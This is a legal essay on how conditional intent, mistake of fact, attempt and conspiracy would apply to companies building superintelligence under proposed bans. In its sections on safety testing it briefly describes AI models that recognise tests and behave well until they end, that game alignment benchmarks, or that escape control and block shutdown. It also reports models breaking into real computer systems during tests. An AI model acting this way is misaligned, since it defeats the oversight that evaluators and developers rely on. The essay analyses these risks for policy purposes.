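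Even a perfectly safe superintelligence could put people out of work. A safety condition could even make the concentration of power worse, because a superintelligence that reliably obeys its owner makes the owner more powerful than one that doesn't. The conditions that developers have published do little to address either harm. Meta's list of catastrophes, for example, includes neither unemployment nor the concentration of power in Meta.

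The definitions in the bills also suggest that "only if safe" doesn't remove the harm. Both the American and the British proposals cover systems that are *able* to overthrow or neutralise a government. An obedient superintelligence would presumably have that ability, even if it used it only when ordered to. Reason complains that the American bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This may be a fair criticism of the policy, but a definition based on ability helps a prosecutor, because a system can meet it even if it behaves well.

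Developer A has a decent answer about jobs. AI already on sale also replaces workers, and the sponsors would leave less advanced systems on the market, so unemployment can hardly be their reason for singling out superintelligence. The answer is much weaker on power, because a superintelligence might give its owner more control over other people than any existing product does.

Finally, trying to build superintelligence might itself be harmful. Sanders and Casar accuse the companies of "racing to develop more and more advanced AI without proper safety precautions". Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. With rivals that close, one company's progress gives the others a reason to hurry, even if that company never builds superintelligence.

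The unfinished systems may also be dangerous. Reason reports that the bill as introduced would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A condition on finishing the work can't remove harm that occurs before it is finished. Someone who stores dynamite in a block of flats doesn't make the neighbours safer by resolving to use it only at a licensed quarry. Developer A passes the first test from the carjacking cases here, because the finished system is safe, but fails the second. If it gives up after a bad test result, the race will already have taken place and the dangerous prototypes will already have been built.

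A's lawyers would reply that a legislature worried about the work itself could prohibit large training runs whatever their purpose, as the American pause and the treaty's computing limits would do. Making an offence depend on purpose suggests that the legislature cares about what the work leads to. A prosecutor could say that purpose is just a convenient way to distinguish the companies in the race from everyone else who uses a lot of computing. Where a ban already limits training separately, the developer's argument seems better than the prosecutor's, because those limits deal with the race directly.

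### Three kinds of ban compared

The table shows only how well each developer's condition matches the harm each kind of ban is meant to prevent. Whatever the match, prosecutors would struggle to find an act to charge Developer B with, because it has not started any work.

| Kind of ban | Developer A: will finish only if its own tests show safety | Developer B: will start only once the ban's conditions for lifting are met |
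|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Misses | Matches only if B is waiting for repeal |
| Until superintelligence can be built safely | Matches, if A and the ban mean the same thing by "safe" | Matches |
| Until there is scientific consensus and public support | Matches in part | Matches |

**A permanent ban and Developer A.** The safety condition appears to be irrelevant under a permanent ban. The closest comparisons are two drug cases that Waxman and colleagues cite. In United States v. Anello (1985), the defendants intended to buy and distribute marijuana only if its quality was good enough, and in United States v. Dworken (1988), the drug deal depended on agreeing the terms of sale. Both sets of convictions involved conspiracy, which, as Scalia pointed out, can require a different intent from the crime itself. Still, the quality condition protected the buyers, and drug laws prohibit marijuana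 whatever its quality. Similarly, safety would make superintelligence a better product, but a permanent ban would still prohibit it.

In the early summary of the American bill by Sanders and Casar, the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as resisting shutdown, but "the destruction" of superintelligence. The sponsors evidently thought that changes could make some dangerous systems acceptable, and they did not include superintelligence among them. The British draft is even clearer, since it expressly rules out the defences closest to A's.

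**A permanent ban and Developer B.** If B is waiting for repeal, its condition matches the ban completely, because repeal leaves no ban to violate and means the legislature has decided that it no longer needs to prevent superintelligence. But if B would accept some other event, such as leading scientists announcing that the safety problem is solved, it is setting its own condition and has the same difficulty as A.

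**A ban until safe and Developer A.** Developer A has its best case under this ban, and its condition may be a full answer. The legislature has said that it wants to prevent superintelligence only while it can't be built safely, so Developer A resembles the person who will keep the coat only if it is theirs. But "safe" can cover a lot. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until AI development can proceed without three risks: extinction caused by misaligned superintelligence, geopolitical instability, and misuse by malicious actors. A company could prove that its superintelligence does exactly what it is told and still have dealt with only the first. A rival state might start a war for fear of being left behind, and a thief could steal the obedient system. Developer A would also have to comply with the treaty's separate restrictions on training and research, whatever it planned to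 do with the finished system.

A narrower ban would suit Developer A better. In a November interview that Reason cites, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" to stop AI that designs and builds better AI from going "unabated" until "we have better control on the situation". If control is all that such a law requires, its condition is much the same as A's own, though "we" presumably means the country and not the company.

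If a ban lasts until superintelligence is safe, Developer B's condition matches the ban's because B adopted it from the ban. B is waiting for whatever the law means by "safe", even if that includes peace between the great powers. Unlike Developer A, B therefore doesn't need to argue about the legislature's purpose.

If a ban lasts until there is both scientific consensus and public support, Developer A's condition covers at most half of what it requires. The test results are relevant to the scientific question, although one company's results are not a consensus. They don't show whether the public wants superintelligence, so A would be willing to build it even if the public opposed it.

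A could argue that scientific consensus matters only because it is good evidence of safety, and that a superintelligence that really is safe won't hurt anyone merely because some scientists still have doubts. This is quite a good argument, at least if A's tests are never wrong. It doesn't work for public support, because the public might understand that a superintelligence was safe and still not want it. Here A is like the thief who takes only insured cars. A's condition serves only part of the ban's purpose, and that probably isn't enough to save A.

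Developer B will wait for both scientific consensus and public support before building superintelligence, so its condition matches that of a ban that lasts until both exist. If scientists agree but the public doesn't support building it, B won't start.

### Reading the harm from the text

A prosecutor under a permanent ban can use the Code's own examples against Developer A. Rape is sex without consent, and theft is taking property that belongs to someone else. A man who plans to have sex only if the other person consents, or to take a coat only if it is his, therefore doesn't plan to do what the law defines as the crime. But a permanent ban covers safe superintelligence as well as unsafe, so if A's tests succeed and it finishes development, it will have done everything the ban forbids. A ban until safe treats A much better because the lack of safety is in effect part of how it defines the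 crime.

A's lawyers can reply that the drafters wrote "harm or evil" rather than "an element of the offence". If they had meant only the elements, they would hardly have needed an exception, because someone who plans only consensual sex doesn't intend rape. On this reading, a court has to ask why the legislature passed the ban. The American sponsors have said repeatedly that they fear systems nobody can control. In their press release, they say the bill "holds these frontier labs to their words", and they quote promises to stop or pause if the technology advances faster than the safeguards. A company that keeps such a promise could say it is doing what the sponsors asked.

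The lawyers could also cite Holloway for this way of reading a statute. Stevens counted conditional intent partly because doing so served the purpose of the carjacking law. If courts can use a statute's purpose to decide that it covers a defendant, they should also be able to use it to decide that it doesn't.

Courts infer a statute's purpose mostly from its text, however, and press releases are poor evidence of it. Stevens quoted two members of Congress in a footnote to show what Congress wanted in 1994, and Scalia ridiculed the quotations as "unusually uninformative". People also support the same bill for different reasons. Cappelletti quotes two endorsements from employees of AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", which is an objection to gambling. Swante Scholz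 of Google DeepMind thought a ban would be a good thing "for the foreseeable future", which falls short of supporting a permanent one.

Although Scalia was dissenting in favour of a carjacker, he also made a more general argument that would help the prosecution. He argued that every statute pursues its goals by particular means, and that the limits on those means are as much a part of its purpose as the goals are. For example, a driver who plans to exceed the speed limit only on an empty road avoids most of the danger the limit exists to prevent, but still plans to break it. Legislatures adopt flat rules partly so that people don't make such judgements for themselves. On this view, a permanent ban could have safety as its only goal and still make no exception for Developer A's condition, because Congress would have chosen to pursue safety by prohibiting superintelligence altogether.

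The rule of lenity would not help A against this argument, because a statute that bans superintelligence without mentioning safety clearly covers safe superintelligence too.

A ban's findings or preamble could affect Developer A's argument, because they are part of what the legislature enacts. Findings that mentioned only loss of control would give A its best chance under a permanent ban, though a court would still hesitate to read an exception into plain words. A longer list of risks would weaken the argument, and lawmakers tend to write long lists. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill to evaluate advanced AI, opens with risks to national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and labour markets. If a ban on superintelligence opened with a similar list, A would have to explain how a successful safety test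 protects civil liberties and jobs.

If a ban comes without findings, its permanence is evidence of its purpose. A legislature that objected only to unsafe superintelligence would have an obvious reason to provide for the possibility that somebody would learn to build a safe one. It might have omitted such a provision because it thought nobody ever would, or because it trusted nobody to recognise a safe one. Developer A could then truthfully say that it shared the legislature's goal, but it would be asking the court to let it rely on a judgement that the legislature had decided nobody should make.

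## Safety conditions that the developer judges and can change

The defence that Developer A's condition removes the harm depended on A's tests never being wrong, but real tests sometimes are. In practice, a company that promises to build superintelligence only if it is safe will build it only if the company *judges* it safe, and that judgement can be mistaken. The company may also choose the test, grade the results and change the test afterwards.

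### How often a system that passes would be unsafe

Suppose a company produces 100 candidate designs for a superintelligence, of which 20 are safe (all figures here are invented). Its safety test is fairly good: 90% of safe designs pass and only 10% of unsafe ones do. So 18 of the 20 safe designs and 8 of the 80 unsafe ones pass, and about 31% of the 26 that pass are unsafe.

A company that could apply "only if it is safe" perfectly would never build an unsafe system. One that applies "only if we judge it safe" would build an unsafe one nearly a third of the time, even though its test is wrong about only one system in ten. Unsafe candidates outnumber safe ones by four to one, so a small fraction of them is still a lot of systems. If the test stays the same and only the share of safe candidates changes, the result moves a long way:

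| Safe candidates out of 100 | Safe ones that pass | Unsafe ones that pass | Share of passing systems that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 80 | 72 | 2 | 3% |

The rate at which unsafe systems pass matters just as much. If only 1% of them passed, the share of passing systems that are unsafe would fall from 31% to about 4%. Passing more of the safe systems hardly helps, because even if all of them passed, 29% of the passing systems would still be unsafe. The pass rate for unsafe systems is also the hardest of these numbers to measure, because measuring it would require testing unsafe superintelligences.

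A safety condition is even weaker if the company can keep testing new systems until one passes. With these figures, each candidate has a 26% chance of passing, so a company that tests ten unrelated candidates has about a 95% chance that at least one passes. The condition would rarely stop such a company, and the first system to pass would still have a 31% chance of being unsafe. The risk is probably higher if the company keeps adjusting a failed system until it passes, since the adjustments may improve the test result without removing the danger.

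The Model Penal Code's exception applies only if the condition cancels the harm. Testing is well worth doing because it reduces the share of unsafe systems from 80% to 31%, but it doesn't cancel the harm, since some systems are still unsafe.

Developer A's lawyers would object that this argument proves too much, because someone who will keep a coat only if it is theirs also has to rely on their own judgement and may misread the label. But their condition is about who owns the coat, and they use their judgement only to apply it. If they discover the mistake the next day, they will take the coat back. A developer could likewise resolve to shut down any system that turned out to be unsafe. However, a superintelligence that has escaped human control may prevent anyone from shutting it down, whereas a coat can still be returned. A's willingness to correct a mistake is evidence of what A intends,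 but it does much less to prevent harm than the same willingness does with a coat.

### Safety judgements in 2026

Nobody has yet had to decide whether a superintelligence is safe, and the closest existing judgments are companies' assessments of their current models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed, at 186 pages. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also listed several ways it might be wrong. For instance, its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, and they might recognize tests more often than it thinks.

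The second of these affects the calculation, because an unsafe system that recognises a test and behaves well until it is over will pass. If half of the 80 unsafe candidates could do that, those 40 would pass, along with 4 of the other 40. Adding the 18 safe systems that pass gives a total of 62, of which 71% would be unsafe.

In October, three researchers at METR, an evaluation non-profit, reviewed the report's section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected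 a higher risk if there had been one.

This offers only modest reassurance to a developer with a safety condition. METR agreed mainly because of limited capabilities, and a superintelligence's capabilities would not be limited. The remaining reasons would be the safeguards, the training and the detection methods, which METR trusted least.

The review was fairly light and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, though its feedback led to some minor changes. Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply. It has responded to a separate METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee on 4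 December that the company broadly agreed with that study's conclusions. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

METR has reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's other risk assessments. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from an earlier model automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone, but was persuaded by evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk had been low,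 but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An outside reviewer has repeatedly found that Anthropic's conclusions were probably right but its reasons for them were too weak. A court would care about those reasons. A developer that keeps drawing conclusions from thin evidence will eventually get one wrong.

Better outside tests would help, but nobody can yet replace the invented 10% with a real figure. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, and the tasks were not hard enough to put an upper limit on what the model could do. Cotra, who works with METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training has taught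 the models to game them.

### Honest mistakes

Developers make mistakes about safety in good faith. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in an automated filter relevant to chemical and biological weapons. It also searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests, and announced three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR came across a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

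Under section 2.04 of the Model Penal Code, a mistake of fact like this is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. An honest belief is therefore enough, even if it is unreasonable, when the offence requires purpose or knowledge, but the belief has to be reasonable when the offence requires only negligence. If the offence requires recklessness, an honest belief is a defence unless the defendant knew there was a serious risk of being wrong and unjustifiably ignored it.

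The best-known American example, Morissette v. United States (1952), concerns ownership. Joseph Morissette, a scrap collector in Michigan, went hunting on an Air Force bombing range in 1948, took three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings, and sold them for an $84 profit. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge wouldn't let the jury consider that belief, and the jury convicted him of stealing government property. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because someone who honestly believes that property is abandoned does not mean to steal it.

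English law once took the same approach to consent. In DPP v Morgan (1975), the House of Lords held that a man who honestly believed a woman was consenting did not intend rape, even if he had no reasonable grounds for the belief. (It upheld the convictions anyway, since no sensible jury would have believed the defendants.) Many people thought the rule intolerable, and the Sexual Offences Act 2003 has since required the belief to be reasonable. Parliament evidently decided that people should have to take care over a belief when being wrong could do such serious harm. The same reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to superintelligence.

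Suppose a ban lasts until superintelligence can be built safely, and makes it a crime to build an unsafe one on purpose. Developer A builds a system that it honestly but wrongly believes is safe. Under the Code's approach, A is not guilty, even if its belief was unreasonable. A charge of recklessness would be much more dangerous to A, because A may know its own error rates. A company that knows that 31% of passing systems are unsafe is knowingly taking a risk with the one it has just built, not simply mistaken about it. Morissette, by contrast, did not think there was a comparable chance that the Air Force wanted its casings back.

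A company could try to avoid this by skipping a test because its managers suspected the system would fail. Courts would probably treat the managers as if they knew it would fail. American judges call this wilful blindness, and they require both a belief that the fact is highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Merely running too few tests would not count, though it might be reckless.

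Under a permanent ban, a mistake about safety is no defence, because the crime does not depend on whether the system is safe. Only a different mistake would help, such as an honest belief that the system fell short of superintelligence. Section 2.04 also limits the defence of mistake, which matters where a ban restricts training separately. If a defendant's conduct would have been another offence on the facts as they believed them to be, they can still be convicted at the level of that offence. A company that thought its system was safe, but knew that its training run was over the legal limit, would be guilty of exceeding the limit.

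Developer B could also make a mistake, by starting work because it wrongly believed the conditions for lifting the ban had been met. If the ban ends automatically when scientists agree, B can say it was mistaken about a fact, what scientists think. But if the ban ends only when Congress repeals it, B has made a mistake about the law, which is usually no excuse. The Code makes an exception for a defendant who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proved wrong, but the defendant must prove this.

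### Telling a real condition from an empty one

The law of mistake mostly helps a developer that has finished a system and formed a belief about it. In a prosecution over an early training run, the developer would not yet have a belief about the finished system, so the court would need to know whether it had really decided to stop if its tests went badly or had only said so.

Contract lawyers have long had to deal with conditions that one party judges for itself. In Mattei v. Hopper (1958), a property developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre, provided that he first obtained leases "satisfactory" to him. The seller backed out and argued that the buyer had promised nothing, since he could always declare himself dissatisfied. The California Supreme Court held that the contract was binding because the buyer had to judge the leases in good faith. The case was not about guilt, but the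 idea carries over well to companies building AI. "Only if we judge it safe" is a real condition as long as the company is prepared to find its system unsafe.

The most useful sign of good faith is probably a test that the company set before it knew the results, because a company that writes the test afterwards can choose one its system passes. Several developers have rewritten their safety pledges, and Anthropic's August report included updated thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a leading company's model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Mowshowitz also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold when it technically hasn't, so on this view the written rules are sincere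 but shouldn't be taken literally.

A court would find it hard to judge the intent of a developer that can change its own safety conditions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defends the changes to Anthropic's scaling policy as necessary flexibility. Rules do sometimes turn out to be badly drafted, and Mowshowitz accepts that a company should be able to relax them given good evidence. A revision is weak evidence of bad faith if the developer made it long before any result and published its reasons, but much stronger evidence if the developer made it the week a model failed.

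An outside judge would be another sign, though it depends on what the judge can do. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which would require an accountant to withdraw from an audit. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's report while Anthropic held a veto suggests that it is more independent in practice than Gyges allows. The objection about authority is harder to answer. If a company may carry on after an evaluator tells it to stop, the evaluator is an adviser and the company is still the judge. A company can also leave its outside checks unused. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's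 directors, could have requested an external review of the August report and had not done so.

Past behaviour may be the most persuasive evidence, because stopping costs money. OpenAI's two-week pause in August would help it show that a bad result can interrupt its work. But companies hold back for many reasons. Anthropic decided not to release a model it calls Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be too dangerous to release, or may simply be specialised for internal tasks. Anthropic also kept using it internally, and the fact that a company keeps a model to itself does not mean it has stopped development. Developer A would need an example in which a failed safety test halted work that the company otherwise wanted to continue.

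Finally, a court could ask who has the power to waive the condition. If the chief executive can override a failed test with an email, the condition restrains only the staff. This shouldn't settle the matter on its own, though, because under Holloway the relevant intent is the one the defendant had at the time of the act. A person who has firmly decided to give up smoking still has the power to buy cigarettes. The power to waive becomes damaging when there is evidence that someone already planned to use it, such as a launch date that left no time to fix a failure.

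None of these signs is essential, and a jury would have to weigh them together as evidence. A small company might be sincere and have no outside evaluator, and a large one could hire distinguished advisers and ignore them.

### Who has to prove it

The US Supreme Court held in In re Winship (1970) that prosecutors in criminal trials must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Under a ban that makes purpose an element, they would have to prove that Developer A had decided to build superintelligence if its tests succeeded.

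It is less clear who has to prove that the safety condition was genuine. The Model Penal Code includes the exception for harm-negating conditions in its rule on what counts as purpose, and does not label it a defence. This suggests that once there is some evidence of such a condition, the prosecution has to disprove it. The judge would decide what harm the ban was meant to prevent, because that is a question about the statute, and the jury would decide what the company had planned.

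The burden of proof could easily decide the case. Under a ban that lasts until superintelligence is safe, jurors might think it 60% likely that Developer A would have overridden a failed test. If the prosecution has to disprove the condition, the jurors must acquit, because 60% is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. If A has to prove on the balance of probabilities that its condition was genuine, A loses. Legislatures have some freedom to choose which side bears the burden. In Patterson v. New York (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make a murder defendant prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, because the prosecution still had to prove every element of murder.

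Whichever side has the burden of proof, the jury may have to guess what the company would have done after a failed test, which is the kind of guessing that worried Scalia in Holloway. The problem is smaller for a developer than for a carjacker, who decides in seconds, may never have thought about resistance, and writes nothing down. A company plans for years and has board minutes, test procedures and staff messages. If those records contain no plan for a failed test, the condition was probably empty.

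Developers train new models every few months, and some of those models fail tests, so a jury may be able to see what the company did instead of guessing. The comparison isn't perfect, because a company that will delay an ordinary product for two weeks might behave differently with a superintelligence nearly finished and a rival close behind. Scalia's worry still partly applies to that last decision, but doubt about one prediction hardly makes the whole inquiry guesswork.

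### The case for letting the developer judge

Developer A's best reply is that someone has to judge whether a superintelligence is safe, since a condition that nobody applied would be useless. A panel of scientists or a government department would also make mistakes, perhaps more often, because the people who built a system usually know most about it. METR's reviews support this to some extent, as they depended heavily on information that Anthropic chose to share. Cotra, who wants much more outside scrutiny, agrees that outsiders struggle to contribute because they know so much less than the companies.

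This is a good answer to the claim that a condition is a sham merely because the developer applies it. The drug buyers in Dworken and Anello also meant to judge the quality of the goods for themselves, and nobody suggested that they would have bought drugs of any quality. The argument also shows that moving the decision to an outside body would not guarantee that systems judged safe are safe, since the 8 unsafe systems would still pass if that body used the same test.

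But the people who know most about a system are not necessarily the right people to decide. Cotra points out that outside scientists would suffer from a loss of control but would gain much less than company employees from going faster, so they would probably balance safety and speed differently. In the calculation, a developer eager to finish might accept a test that 10% of unsafe systems pass, while an outsider would insist on one that only 1% pass.

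Aviation shows why it can be sensible to let developers help judge the safety of their own products, and how doing so can fail. American regulators have long let aircraft manufacturers' own engineers do much of the work of certifying new designs, because those engineers understand the aircraft best. Boeing's 737 MAX was certified this way, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the flight-control software involved. The regulator still relies on manufacturers' engineers for much of the technical work, but after the crashes it took back from Boeing the job of signing off each new 737 MAX as fit to fly.

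## Research done before the safety condition is met

Developer A hasn't built a superintelligence and may never pass its own tests. Prosecutors who charged it today would have to point to something it has already done, because an intention is not a crime by itself. In Holloway, Stevens tied the carjacker's intent to the moment he took the car, and a developer's intent would also have to accompany some act. That act could be a theoretical paper, a safety experiment, an order for chips, a large training run, or the final step that turns a strong system into a superintelligence.

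If the word "develop" in a ban covers only the final step, the earlier work is at most an attempt, or a conspiracy if several people agreed to it. The law on attempt and conspiracy comes from cases about drug deals, robberies and bombs, so applying it to a developer is an inference.

### Where preparation ends and attempt begins

Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that "eminent judges have been puzzled where to draw the line" between preparing for a crime and attempting it. At common law, courts mostly considered how close the defendant had come to finishing. In People v. Rizzo (1927), four men, two of them armed, drove around New York looking for a man carrying a payroll. Police arrested them before they found him, so the state's highest court held that they hadn't attempted robbery.

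English courts also treat much of the groundwork for a crime as preparation rather than an attempt. In R v Geddes (1996), a teacher found an intruder in a school lavatory, and police later found the intruder's rucksack, which contained a knife, rope and tape. The Court of Appeal quashed the man's conviction for attempted false imprisonment. He had equipped himself and got into position, but he had not approached a pupil, so his acts were still "merely preparatory".

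Under section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code, conduct counts as an attempt earlier. A person is guilty of an attempt if they purposely take a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime, and the step strongly corroborates their purpose. The Code's examples include lying in wait, searching for a victim and scouting the location, so Rizzo's gang would probably have been guilty.

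Congress has never defined attempt, and most federal courts have adopted the Code's test. The First Circuit, the federal court of appeals for most of New England, explained its reasons for doing so in *United States v. Dworken* (1988). It saw the law of attempt as a way to identify people who have shown they are ready to commit crimes, so it cared less about how close they came than about how clearly their acts revealed a criminal purpose. The acts must point unequivocally to a crime if they are the only evidence of intent, but if there is separate evidence, such as an admission, they need only corroborate it.

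That rule works against a company that has published its aims. A firm that never mentions superintelligence can say that its chips and training runs are for a better coding assistant, and the prosecution will have to rule that out. Developer A has already announced what its work is for. But an open admission still isn't enough without supporting conduct, because people often talk about things they never do.

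### Buyers who wanted to check the quality

The closest parallel to "only if it turns out well" in the American cases is a drug buyer who wants to see the goods first. In the summer of 1982, smugglers were looking for customers for a large store of marijuana near Bangor, Maine. David Root came at a friend's invitation but was too drunk on the first evening to talk business. The next day he inspected the marijuana and said he was "thinking about" buying it. His friend later reported that the buyer had found it "too musty". Root was still in Bangor two days after the inspection, and told federal agents there that he had come to see his favourite bartender and eat lobster.

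A jury convicted Root of conspiracy, and he appealed, arguing that he had never agreed to buy anything. Stephen Breyer, who later joined the majority in *Holloway*, wrote the First Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Anello* (1985). He reasoned that agreeing to buy marijuana if its quality is adequate is still agreeing to buy it, at least as long as the buyer thinks the condition is likely to be met. Root had apparently brought a lot of cash and had stayed after seeing the goods, which suggested that he thought the marijuana would probably be good enough. His complaint about mustiness might have been a withdrawal, but the jury could reasonably treat it as haggling.

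Dworken concerned a 1986 police sting in which an undercover agent, Michael Cunniff, offered to sell 53,000 pounds of marijuana, though only samples of it existed. Jay Dworken, acting as broker, brought possible buyers to a hotel in Portland, Maine, where officers secretly videotaped them. Steven Rogove looked at a sample, rejected a price of $360 a pound and proposed $320. William Gay tentatively agreed to take 30,000 pounds. He wanted it sent to his warehouse, where he would inspect it before paying and reject it if the quality disappointed him. The deal collapsed because Cunniff insisted on receiving the money in Maine.

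Lawyers often cite the case alongside Anello, but the jury acquitted every defendant of the single large conspiracy the government had charged, and convicted Dworken, Rogove and Gay of attempting to possess marijuana with intent to distribute it. Rogove argued that his intent was only conditional. The First Circuit replied that every unfinished crime depends on conditions, and that a defendant is liable if he "reasonably believed that the conditions would obtain". It made an exception for conditions with virtually no chance of being met, because someone who would buy only at three cents a kilogram, for example, poses no real danger.

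This argument helps the managers who give themselves a one in twenty chance of ever passing their safety tests. Their odds are much better than the three-cent buyer's, but they hardly support a reasonable belief that the condition will be met. A company that tells investors it expects to solve the safety problem within a few years can't make this argument. It is also unclear how much of it still holds after Holloway, where Stevens did not make likelihood part of the test.

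Gay closely resembles Developer A. He wanted the deal to go ahead, but only if the marijuana met a standard that he had set and would apply himself. He planned to inspect it in his own warehouse, by which time he would already have possessed it. Developer A has the same problem if its decisive safety tests can only be run on a finished system. It would have to build a superintelligence to find out whether its condition for building one was met, and under a permanent ban it would already have committed the offence by then.

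The comparison is much weaker in other respects. If the ban lasts only until superintelligence is safe, A's condition concerns what the legislature cares about, whereas the buyers' condition was the quality of the marijuana, which doesn't matter to the legislature. The buyers also had no plausible innocent reason for what they did, but a large training run has many commercial uses. They could have had the drugs within days, while A may be years away from a system that nobody yet knows how to build.

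That last difference matters less than it might seem. The buyers were guilty even though Cunniff's load was imaginary, because the Code judges a defendant's step by the circumstances as the defendant believed them to be. So if Developer A believed at the time that safe superintelligence was possible, it couldn't escape a charge of attempt by calling experts to testify otherwise.

Some negotiations amount to neither offence. In *United States v. Melchor-Lopez* (1980), the defendants talked at length about selling or buying heroin, but the Ninth Circuit found no agreement to go through with a deal. In *Dworken*, the First Circuit also left open whether Rogove would have been guilty if he had merely gone to Maine, heard the offer, rejected it and left, calling that "a much more difficult case". Developer C, which has discussed superintelligence without deciding to build it, is closer to a buyer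 who is still considering whether to deal at all.

### Agreements that depend on a condition

Conspiracy can apply at an earlier stage than attempt because, as Child points out in *Understanding Ulterior Mens Rea*, the agreement does not have to come close in time to the crime. In principle, Developer A's managers could commit conspiracy on the day they adopt their plan, although most federal conspiracy charges also require someone to act on it, even if the act is as innocent as hiring an engineer.

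Under the English statute, people are guilty of conspiracy if carrying out their agreement as they intend will necessarily involve an offence. The Court of Appeal considered the word "necessarily" in R v Reed (1982). Reed had agreed to put people considering suicide in touch with another man, who would either talk them out of it or help them die, depending on what he thought best. The plan might never have led to a crime, but the court upheld Reed's conviction and explained the rule with two examples.

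In one example, two people agree to drive from London to Edinburgh in a time they can achieve without speeding only if the traffic is exceptionally light. They aren't guilty of conspiring to speed, because they might keep the agreement without speeding. In the other, two people agree to rob a bank if it seems safe when they get there. They are guilty of conspiracy, because their condition affects only whether they go ahead, and carrying out the plan would mean committing robbery.

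In the bank example, "safe" means safe for the robbers, whereas Developer A's condition is meant to protect everyone else. That difference makes A less blameworthy and might bring it within the Model Penal Code's exception for harm-negating conditions. It does not affect the reasoning in Reed, where the question is whether the finished plan includes a crime. A's plan does include one if there is a permanent ban. Developer C is much like the drivers, since it can do everything it has decided to do without ever building a superintelligence.

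The Court of Appeal confirmed the rule in R v Jackson (1985). Friends of a man on trial for burglary agreed to shoot him in the leg so that the judge would be more lenient if the jury convicted him. They argued that the jury might acquit him, in which case there would be no sentence to influence. The court held that they had still conspired to pervert the course of justice, because their plan would involve the offence if the jury convicted him.

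The House of Lords took the same view in R v Saik (2006). Lord Nicholls, in a passage quoted in the Law Commission's *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009), wrote that an agreement to rob a bank "if the coast is clear" is still a conspiracy to rob, and that only "fanciful" conditions would make a difference. The commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, agreed and gave two examples. Someone who joins a robbery only on condition that nobody uses or threatens violence does not intend robbery, because robbery by definition involves one or the other. Someone who agrees to import drugs on the same condition does intend to import drugs, and their dislike of violence could at most reduce their sentence. Developer A is like the drug importer if the law bans superintelligence permanently, and more like the reluctant robber if the law bans it only until it is safe.

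The Law Commission also discussed a case that resembles self-assessed safety. In O'Hadhmaill (1996), IRA members made bombs during a ceasefire, intending to use them if it ended. The Court of Appeal held that this was a conspiracy to cause explosions. The textbook *Smith and Hogan* objected that the condition might depend so much on the plotters' own later view of events that they had no real intention. The commission replied that many conditions require some judgement. One robber may think the coast is clear when there are no guards in sight, and another may only care whether the police are waiting. Deciding whether superintelligence is safe requires much more judgement than deciding whether the coast is clear, but the reply seems to work for Developer A too.

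Saik's own case helps Developer C more. Saik ran a currency exchange office in London, and prosecutors accused him of converting large amounts of drug money, according to the Law Gazette's *R v Abdul Rahman Saik* (2006). He admitted only to suspecting where the cash came from. The House of Lords allowed his appeal because conspiring to launder money requires knowing or intending that the money will be criminal. By analogy, suspecting that its next model might be a superintelligence would not make C a conspirator.

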